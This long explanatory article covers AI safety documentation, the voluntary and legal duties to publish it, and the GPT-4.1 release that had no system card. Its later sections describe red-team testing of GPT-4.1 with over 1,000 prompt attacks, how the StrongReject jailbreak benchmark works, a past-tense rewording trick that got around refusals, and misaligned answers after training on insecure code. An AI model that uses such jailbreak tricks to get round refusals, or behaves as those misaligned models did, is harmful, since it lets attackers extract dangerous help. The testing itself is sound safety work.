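# Which AI model releases require full safety documentation

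## Safety documents and the events that call for them

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a safety document when they release an important new model. The document describes the tests the company ran, the results, and the protections it added before release. Some companies have promised to publish such documents, and California law now requires them for certain models. Neither the promises nor the law cover every release, so whether a model needs a document depends largely on whether its release counts as important enough. In 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published no safety document for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". Most disputes like this are about the trigger, which is the event or model property that creates a duty to test a model again or publish a document about it.

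### System cards, model cards and addenda

The most complete of these documents is the system card, a developer's published report on a model's safety tests, their results and the safeguards in place at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a system card as a "detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" a model's safety risks before deployment.

OpenAI published a recent example, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 3 September, the day it released the model. The card opens with seven headline points, including that Astra reaches the top level of cyberattack capability in OpenAI's risk policy and that its written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It then briefly describes the training data, lists the precautions for using the model inside the company, and reports a long series of tests. Many of these cover conduct, including whether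 the model refuses harmful requests, how it treats users under 18, and whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or email for the model to find). Astra's success rate against prompt injections was 99.79%, up from 96.23%. Other tests concern alignment, which here means roughly whether the model stays within what people have authorised it to do. In a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model. A further group of tests measures what the model could contribute to a biological or cyber attack. Outside organisations ran some of the tests, among them SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

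By 29 September OpenAI had corrected the card's scores on a health test that it had misconfigured, rewritten parts of the account of the alignment tests, and added two appendices, one for the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and one for a product built on Astra. A card can therefore grow to cover models that the public had not seen when it first appeared. In the appendix on Sol and Luna, OpenAI describes the section on safeguards as a public summary of a fuller internal report, which includes details that could help attackers.

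A model card is usually shorter than a system card and gives a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Google issues one with a release. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers the model's inputs, training data, benchmark scores, known weaknesses and safety results. Google puts fuller detail in a technical report, which it publishes once per model family. The names don't reliably indicate what the documents contain. Google's model card includes results on biological weapons and cyberattacks, which a reader might expect only in a system card. In his review *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called OpenAI's system card "only an OpenAI model card" and a light read, and said it lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain.

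An addendum reports what changed since an earlier system card and relies on that card for the rest. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model so that it would respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, compares the new version with the 15 August version on baseline safety tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, for a new model family released that December, also relies on earlier cards, describing the approach to safety as "largely the same" as in the previous two. An addendum can cover many topics. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, has its own sections on training data, jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations and alignment.

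People outside the company read these documents partly because they have little other information. Before GPT-5.6's general release, Mowshowitz thought its system card was the best hint about what the model was like. A card also lets readers dispute the developer's interpretation. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, replied that as models improve, tests become more misleading and the models become harder to align, so similar scores mean alignment has fallen behind. He could make this argument only because OpenAI had published the comparison. He also notes that a card has to include many unsurprising results in case something later goes wrong, so it also serves as a record.

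### How a model reaches its users

Training begins with pre-training on an enormous body of data. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google lists public web documents, computer code, images, audio and video. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, partly by showing it examples of instructions with good responses. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a simple example. To make the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree, OpenAI scored its answers for sycophancy and used the score as the reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the model's sycophancy score was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the older GPT-4o.

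A developer can repeat post-training on the same underlying model and release successive versions under almost the same name. Each fixed version is called a snapshot. Google released one snapshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as "Experimental" and another in May as "Preview". The May snapshot scored higher on a coding test (75.6% against 70.4%) but lower on a competition mathematics test (83.0% against 86.7%), so whether it was more capable depends on the test. Snapshots also make system cards harder to compare. When OpenAI compares a new model with an old one, it tests a recent snapshot of the old model, so the figures may differ slightly from those in the old model's own card.

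Developers also sell models in several sizes. GPT-5.6 came as Sol (the flagship), Terra (which costs less) and Luna (the fastest and cheapest). GPT-5 had smaller "mini" and "nano" versions, while its "pro" version was the same model set to use more computation on each answer.

Models are released in stages. The first users are normally the developer's own staff, and OpenAI made Astra widely available to them as a coding agent only after alignment tests and a period of restricted use. A preview then opens the model to some outsiders, or to anyone willing to use an unfinished product. At general availability, the developer offers the finished product to all its customers. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a preview, during which it continued testing and coordinating with partners. It published a system card for the preview and a second card on 9 July 2026. Google, by contrast, planned to publish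 its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 series after general availability, so users of the earlier versions had at most the model card. A model can also be at two stages at once. Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that the model would be available soon but that only a group of testers could initially use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

### Safety frameworks and dangerous-capability evaluations

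A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, compares these policies and counts twelve companies that have published one. Most of the policies centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates an unprecedented route to harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place even during development. By METR's count, nine of the twelve policies define capability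 thresholds. Nine also set out when or how often the company will test, though the two groups of nine are not identical.

To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. One evaluation that OpenAI ran on Astra covers practical laboratory knowledge that textbooks leave out. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves and composed 156 questions in which someone makes a realistic mistake and the experiment fails. The model has to find the mistake. OpenAI's reference score was 36.4%, the 80th percentile in a group of twelve experts, and Astra scored 48.4%. For some tests, OpenAI uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals, because a refusal would hide what the model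 can do.

Test results alone rarely settle which capability level a model has reached. OpenAI set provisional thresholds for three new biology tests at the Critical level using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one test it also used a statistical baseline. It admits that setting these thresholds is difficult. Differences between models can be easier to interpret than how far each model is from a threshold. On a test of exploiting recently disclosed software flaws, Astra had a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for Sol and zero for Luna, which helps explain why OpenAI placed only Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

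### Testing, publishing, and how much to publish

Someone who complains that a release had no proper system card may mean that the developer should have tested the model again, that it should have published its findings, or that what it published lacked detail. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others.

Developers often argue that results for an earlier or stronger model make a new test unnecessary. Google sets alarm levels well below its actual thresholds and reasons that if a model stays under the alarm level, models built before the next scheduled round of tests will stay under the threshold. This assumes that capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so Google also tests after exceptional jumps. For the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests, because the March version had reached the alarm level only in that domain. On the main benchmark,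 the May version solved 22 of 48 challenges and the March version 21. These scores fit Google's reasoning for cyberattacks but are no evidence about biological weapons, for which Google ran no new test. OpenAI had a more direct reason for skipping the Critical-level biology tests for GPT-6 Luna, which had scored below an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every test at the High level. For the "pro" setting of GPT-5, OpenAI did not rerun any safety evaluations and treated the results for the ordinary setting as "strong proxies". This inference seems safer for refusals than for dangerous capabilities, since the "pro" setting uses extra computation to produce better answers.

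Publishing test results serves people outside the company, since a developer can use the results to decide whether to release a model without showing them to anyone. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as saying that it uses its safety evaluations internally as one part of such decisions. A developer can therefore accept that it must test a model but deny that it must publish the results. If it publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed its tests or was never tested. For GPT-5's "pro" setting, OpenAI disclosed that it had not tested and explained why, so readers can at least judge the reason. The argument that a model is no more capable than its predecessor is thus mainly a reason to skip new tests, and a much weaker reason to tell the public nothing. Timing also matters, since users had the October 2025 version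 of ChatGPT's default model for 24 days before the addendum with its test results came out.

OpenAI alone used four forms of safety documentation in eight weeks of 2026. On 22 September, it covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the Astra card. On 7 October, it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which is labelled "October 2026 update" and is not titled as a card or an addendum. It published an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and a complete new card, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. Shorter forms are useful because repeating every unchanged result makes the new ones harder to find. Even Mowshowitz, a patient reader of these documents, skips whatever looks the way he expected. But a short document depends on the quality of the older one it refers to. If the approach to safety is "largely the same", the reader has to find the earlier card and work out which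 parts of it still hold for the new model.

A duty to publish can come from a voluntary pledge to governments or the public, a company's own framework, or a statute. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later by METR's count. A company's own framework can also commit it to publishing test results, on terms that the company wrote and may revise. Statutes apply whether or not the company agrees. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. It also requires a transparency report when a new frontier model is deployed, and a system card can serve as that report.

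## Frontier and significant models in the voluntary pledges

Developers' first promises to publish safety reports appear in three voluntary texts: the commitments companies made to the White House in July 2023, the code of conduct the G7 issued that October, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. All three apply only to advanced models, but they define that category differently. Whether a text covers a release depends on which models the release is compared with, at what date and on which abilities, and on who makes the comparison.

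### Which models each text covers

Seven companies made the White House commitments of July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth of the eight commitments in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include safety evaluations, serious limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. A separate clause limits the scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives the example of models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

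The comparison is therefore with the best released model from any company, which for text meant GPT-4. The comparison date depends on what "current" means, which can be read in two ways. The only guidance on comparing abilities is the word "overall", with no test or rule for weighing one skill against another. It is therefore unclear how to classify a model that improves at coding but gets worse at mathematics, as one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Nobody outside the company is responsible for making the comparison, so in practice the developer decides.

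Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September 2023 under a different scope. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This suits companies that had never led the industry and might otherwise have promised very little. It is unclear whether the new scope applies to the original seven. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the White House as having modified the scope of the commitments, but the copy in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* has the July wording.

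The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* applies to "the most advanced AI systems". The third of its eleven actions is to report publicly on what these systems can and cannot do, which "should include" transparency reports for "all new significant releases". The code doesn't define "most advanced" or "significant" by reference to a particular model, date or list of abilities. It encourages organisations to assess themselves, so here too the developer decides which releases qualify. The code goes further than the White House text by saying that reports should be "kept up-to-date", so a change to a model already in use could require a revised report even if nobody would call the change a new release.

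The Seoul commitments come closest to a definition. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model that only matches the most advanced one therefore counts, whereas under the White House wording it has to be better. The definition contains no date. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the previous summit in 2023, used almost the same definition but referred to "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the definition reads more naturally as one that changes as the industry advances. It requires a broad range of abilities but specifies no test for them. The signatories promise to take advice from "trusted actors",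 including their home governments, when they set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they make no such promise about deciding which of their models are frontier models.

The Seoul commitments are also vaguer about what signatories must publish on a particular model. The signatories affirm a list of "current best practices", one of which is to report publicly on capabilities and limitations. They also promise public transparency about how they assess and manage risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text does not require a separate document for each release, and it does not use the word "significant" in connection with releases.

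### A fixed bar or a moving bar

The July 2023 pledge was meant to last for years, which makes the meaning of "current" unclear. If it means current in July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4, and nearly every general-purpose model that a leading developer has released since then exceeds it. If it means current at the time of each new release, the threshold rises whenever a new model takes the lead, and the pledge covers only a model that surpasses all the others.

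Tim Fist, then a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments would not apply to any system less capable than GPT-4 or equal to it, and probably not to narrower systems either. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe the pledge as covering major releases "more powerful than the current state of the art at the time". This sounds more like a threshold that rises with the state of the art, although "at the time" could also mean July 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model they were writing about, would probably pass either threshold, since Google had presented it as the leader on common benchmarks.

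The two readings give different results for a model that beats GPT-4 but trails the best model available when it is released. There is no agreed scale of overall ability, which is part of the difficulty, but suppose there were one on which GPT-4 scores 50 and the best model on the market scores 80. If a company releases a model that scores 70, it must publish a report under a fixed bar, because the model scores above GPT-4, but not under a moving bar, because the model scores below the current leader. The table adds two variations, one in which the company already owns the leading model and one in which the new model ties with the leader. The September scope also contains the word "current", and the table shows it as a moving bar.

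| Rule | New model scores 70, company's previous best 60 | New model scores 70, company already has the 80 | New model scores 80, company's previous best 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023, fixed bar | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| White House, July 2023, moving bar | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| White House, September 2023, moving bar | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
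| Seoul, compared with the single leader | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The Seoul row could cover more models than this. "The most advanced models" is plural, and if the group includes every model scoring 65 or higher, a model that scores 70 is a frontier model. The Hiroshima code has no row because it contains no rule for comparing models. Its text equally supports counting a system that scores 70 among "the most advanced" and leaving it out.

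There is a good case for reading the July wording as a fixed bar. The phrase "currently released models" is followed by a list of products on sale that month, so it is hard to read as anything but a description of July 2023. With a fixed bar, the word "significant" is also the main thing that excludes minor releases, whereas with a moving bar it would be nearly redundant, because a model that overtakes the whole industry is almost certain to be significant. The purpose of the reports also seems to favour a fixed bar, since a model that can help someone attack a computer network is no less able to do so after a competitor releases a better one.

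The case for the moving bar rests mostly on the word "frontier". *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable "at a given time", which is how most people use the term. The named models come after "e.g.", so they may only illustrate where the frontier was at the time. A fixed bar also covers more models every year, eventually including cheap ones that nobody considers dangerous. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) describes the same dilemma for legislators, who burden fairly benign models if they draw the line too broadly but may miss risky ones if they draw it too narrowly.

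A moving bar makes a developer's duty depend on its competitors' releases. Suppose two companies plan to launch models scoring 81 and 82 in the same week. Both owe a report if the weaker model comes out first, but only the stronger model's developer owes one if the order is reversed. The weaker model's developer can therefore avoid the duty by waiting a few days.

On balance, the July text seems to set a fixed bar and the Seoul text a moving one. All seven companies that made the original White House pledges also signed at Seoul, so a model can be covered by one of a company's pledges but not another. When OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model", for instance, it gave a reason that would count under a moving bar but not a fixed one.

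### What makes a release significant

To qualify under the White House or Hiroshima texts, a release must be "significant" as well as above the threshold, but neither text defines "significant". The word could refer to the model's abilities, the size of the change from the previous version, or the number of people who will use the model. A release can be significant by one of these measures and not by another. A modest revision of a chatbot's default model may reach hundreds of millions of people without adding any new skill, while a much stronger model may go only to a few specialists.

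In the White House phrase "new significant model public releases", "significant" could describe the model or the release. In the Hiroshima phrase it describes the release. The White House text also includes a separate promise to develop a testing regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope", which uses "major" where the reporting promise uses "significant". The drafters probably didn't choose these adjectives carefully enough to intend a difference, though a lawyer might argue that they did, and that some releases need testing but no report.

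A developer whose model is above the fixed threshold can therefore still decline to publish by calling the release minor, and outsiders have no agreed standard for proving it wrong. The text would also support treating every new version as significant.

### Whether anyone can show a breach

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept the White House pledge. Because the commitments "do not provide decidable criteria", they broke them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on public information up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Ambiguous wording was a main source of the disagreements, which the group settled by discussion.

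All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the one for reporting safety evaluations. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence to award the point, so it does not prove a breach. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers judged each company by its flagship, partly because the July text names flagships and the September text refers to a company's most advanced model. They accept that other models may also be in scope. A company could therefore have earned full marks for reporting while publishing nothing about its other models, which account for most of the disputed releases.

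A developer would most clearly breach the White House pledge by widely releasing a new industry-leading model and never publishing a report on it. Even then, the developer could say the report is on its way, as Google did over Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, because the reporting commitment has no deadline. Critics can point to the introduction to the July text, which describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and explains that this means testing them and making the results public. That suggests the report is due by launch day. Nolan and Kahn reported the missing Gemini document as an apparent violation of Google's promises to the US government and at international summits. The accusation is strongest under the White House pledge, which almost certainly covered the model, leaving only the timing in doubt.

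A breach of the Hiroshima code is harder to establish. The code lists actions that organisations "should" take, in a manner "commensurate to the risks", and the G7 calls the whole document voluntary guidance. Wang and colleagues note that companies have not signed it in the way they signed national commitments, though Nolan and Kahn count Google among those that agreed to comply. One can fairly say that a company fell short of the code, but showing that it broke a promise would require finding one that is specific enough.

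The Seoul commitments do not require a system card, so a missing one proves little. But the signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and anyone can check whether they did without first deciding what counts as a frontier model. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. This is consistent with the list that METR published in December 2025, which leaves out six of the original signatories: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

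Vague wording can also protect a company that does only a little. Another of the White House commitments covers rewards for people who report flaws. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI developers, says that even a scheme that excludes many problems with the models arguably complies. A thin report about a new model would presumably comply too. The White House also created no means of enforcement. JD Supra's *Busy Week in AI* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could investigate a major violation or a false claim of compliance as a deceptive practice. A false claim looks like the easier case, since the agency would not have to work out what the pledge required.

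### Where the pledges stand in 2026

Nobody has formally withdrawn the White House pledge. The companies' commitments were separate from President Biden's executive order on AI and, as Wang and colleagues point out, were not undone when the order was rescinded. The pledge may nevertheless have expired. The companies said they intended it to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", and by Maldonado's count three US states and the European Union now have statutes on the most capable models. A developer could argue that California's transparency reports have replaced the reporting commitment. But the pledge also covers other matters, including watermarks and research on bias, and does not provide for commitments to lapse one at a time. It is also unclear whether a state law is the kind of regulation the companies had in mind.

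Anthropic's treatment of the pledge shows how uncertain the pledge's status has become. In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that the company had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reports that separate Biden-era commitments on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

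The Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments have no end date, and companies still cite them. The Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and they have changed more important commitments than those on reporting. At Seoul they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near such thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the reviewers calling this "moving the goalposts".

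Some developers now describe their reporting duty in their own words. On its voluntary commitments page, last updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic promises a model card, system card or addendum with "each new model family release". It cites Hiroshima and Seoul beside this promise, but not the 2023 White House pledge. The promise does not depend on how a model compares with competitors' models, so a model that trails the industry leader still gets a document if it begins a new family. The company again decides whether it does, since it names its own models.

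## Frontier relative to what: the case of GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first it offered them only through its API, the interface that other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. It published no system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. OpenAI did not specify which models it was comparing GPT-4.1 with, or on which abilities.

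### What GPT-4.1 could do

OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 mainly as a model for programming. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix a described fault in a body of code, it solved 54.6% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. GPT-4o, which it was meant to improve on, solved 33.2%, and GPT-4.5, a much larger model from that February, solved 38.0%. (The text of the post puts the lead over GPT-4.5 at 26.6 points, but the scores in its table differ by 16.6.) OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because they would not run on its systems. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1%. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which scored 69.1% on the same test.

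The launch post also includes results for two older reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini. SWE-Lancer and Aider are two more coding tests, GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| SWE-Lancer | 35.1% | 32.6% | 37.3% | 32.1% | 18.0% |
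| Aider (edits to existing files) | 52.9% | 18.2% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 60.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4o on every test but leads the whole group on only one, and each of the three coding tests has a different leader. It is well behind the reasoning models on mathematics and science. So OpenAI had good reason to deny that GPT-4.1 was its most capable model overall. But for the two days before o3 came out, GPT-4.1 had the highest score of any released OpenAI model on the coding test that the company put first.

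The same post makes GPT-4.1 sound more important than the statement to TechCrunch does. OpenAI calls it "a leading model for coding", reports a state-of-the-art score on a test of understanding long videos (72.0%, up from 65.3% for GPT-4o) and describes the model as "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI". Launch posts are promotional and shouldn't be read as admissions about a pledge. But the White House pledge also uses the word "significant" to describe releases that need a report, and the post contains no safety results.

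### The first reactions and an outside test

When a reporter asked OpenAI to clarify its policy, a spokesperson pointed to two texts, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. One was the scope clause of the 2023 White House pledge. That clause exempts GPT-4.1 only if its threshold moves over time, so OpenAI was evidently reading it that way.

The spokesperson also cited the new version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The cited passages prioritize "severe" harms and deployments that have a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks no existing Safeguards Report covers. A Safeguards Report describes the protections on a model that has reached a high level of dangerous capability.

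Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to how the company had changed its policy. He accepted that people could disagree about whether developers need to test fine-tuned versions of their models, and he thought it better to drop a promise than to keep it in the policy and ignore it. But he wanted OpenAI to be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment", and that criticism would apply even if GPT-4.1 turned out to be safe.

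Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, which sells security testing for AI systems, had a more practical objection. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so he expected many of them to switch. He told CyberScoop that he could see the consistency in distinguishing frontier models from others, but that the distinction didn't make sense to him for a model so many companies would use.

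SplxAI's *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) describes how his team tested what happens when a company does switch. They built a chatbot that gives financial advice. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives its chatbot, included a fake administrator login and payment token for the chatbot to protect. They then ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in 11 categories that included data theft, phishing, profanity and luring the chatbot off topic.

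With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as many tests as GPT-4o. When the team edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for the new model, GPT-4.1 failed three times as many as GPT-4o. Elsewhere, SplxAI's report gives the threefold figure for the unedited prompt, so the exact ratio for each version is uncertain. Finally, the team wrote a new prompt from scratch, and GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. Jurinčić said this took four to five hours.

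These results are weaker evidence against GPT-4.1 than the ratios suggest. SplxAI had written the original prompt for GPT-4o, which gave the older model an advantage, and it did not test GPT-4o with the rewritten prompt. The ratios also leave out the base rate, and three times a very small number of failures may still be small. SplxAI also sells the kind of testing it recommends. But GPT-4.1's good result with the rewritten prompt supports SplxAI's explanation that the model follows instructions more literally, so protections that GPT-4o had inferred from a loosely worded prompt stopped working. OpenAI's launch post advised customers to write explicit prompts but did not warn them that their existing prompts might now protect them less, which is the sort of finding a system card could have included.

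### The scores OpenAI published in May

A month later OpenAI put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT. Paying subscribers got it first, and GPT-4.1 mini became the default small model for everyone, including free users. OpenAI had meant to keep GPT-4.1 in the API, but users had asked for it in ChatGPT, according to a post by research lead Michelle Pokrass that VentureBeat quotes. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT about nine months later, on 13 February 2026, and made no change to the API at that time, according to its *Model release notes*.

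On 14 May 2025 OpenAI also opened its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of safety results for its models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists GPT-4.1 among the models covered. The hub covers four kinds of test: whether a model refuses forbidden requests, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it gets facts wrong, and whether it obeys the right party when instructions conflict. OpenAI promised to update the page periodically.

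The next table compares the GPT-4.1 scores that VentureBeat copied from the hub with the scores OpenAI (2025) published in the GPT-4.5 system card in February. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, standard set | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Refusals, harder set | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
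| StrongReject jailbreak test | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Obeying the system prompt over the user | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

GPT-4.1 is about as good as its non-reasoning predecessors on most rows, but not on StrongReject, where it scores 0.23. In this test, researchers rephrase each of a set of forbidden questions with many known jailbreak techniques, and a program grades how harmful the answers are. The reported score counts only the most effective 10% of techniques for each question. A score of 0.23 therefore means that when an attacker picks the techniques that work best on GPT-4.1, the answers are on average much closer to fully harmful than to fully safe. It does not mean that 77% of jailbreaks worked. This near-worst case matters because a determined attacker will look for the techniques that work best.

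GPT-4.1 seems to have been easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o, although the two scores come from different months and OpenAI may have changed the test or the GPT-4o snapshot in between. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models is much more reliable. The 0.97 that OpenAI reported for o3 on StrongReject is the share of all answers that were acceptable, so it isn't comparable with a score based on the worst 10%, which is a far harder standard.

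A fairer comparison came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August, alongside scores for its own models. Its test used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations each, so the worst 10% is about two variations per question. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly less robust than o3 and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model released with o3. The simple trick of rewording a request as a question about how people did something in the past worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's staff read many of the answers and found errors by the grading program, but they still called the lower robustness of these two models "extremely clear". All four models were then in use in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning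 models resistant to jailbreaks and general chat models such as GPT-4.1 open to misuse. However, neither company ranked GPT-4.1 below GPT-4o in its published conclusions.

The researcher Owain Evans reported in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to eight test questions substantially more often than GPT-4o did. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which used 30 answers to each of eight questions, found that alignment fell in both models after such training. These results are evidence about what further training can do to GPT-4.1, but they provide little evidence about the model as OpenAI sold it.

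### The argument for publishing no card

OpenAI never set out its reasoning in full, but the passages that its spokesperson cited suggest an argument like this:

1. A model that is weaker than one OpenAI has already assessed adds little severe risk.
2. The purpose of a full safety report is to show whether a model poses severe risk.
3. Therefore OpenAI need not publish a full report on a weaker model.

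The argument is stronger than critics tended to acknowledge. Someone who wants help with a weapon and can use o3 gains little from a model that knows less. Testing also takes staff time that could be spent on more dangerous models, and in April 2025 OpenAI was about to launch o3.

Whether weaker models add little risk depends on what "weaker" means. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. Coding skill is relevant to the last two. GPT-4.1 was worse at science than the OpenAI models that already had system cards on 14 April, but better at fixing software on SWE-bench, so nobody outside the company could be sure that it was weaker in the areas the framework tracks. The release of o3 largely removed this doubt. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reports that o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges,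 compared with the 2% reported for GPT-4.5 in that model's card. OpenAI still concluded that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any of the three areas. If o3 is better than GPT-4.1 at everything relevant, GPT-4.1 does not reach that threshold either.

This is an inference, though, since OpenAI published no hacking or biology results for GPT-4.1 at launch, and the hub has no tests of that kind. There was also less room for error in biology than the word "weaker" suggests, because OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. GPT-4.1 did score nine points below o1 on the science questions in the launch post, which is at least reassuring about biology.

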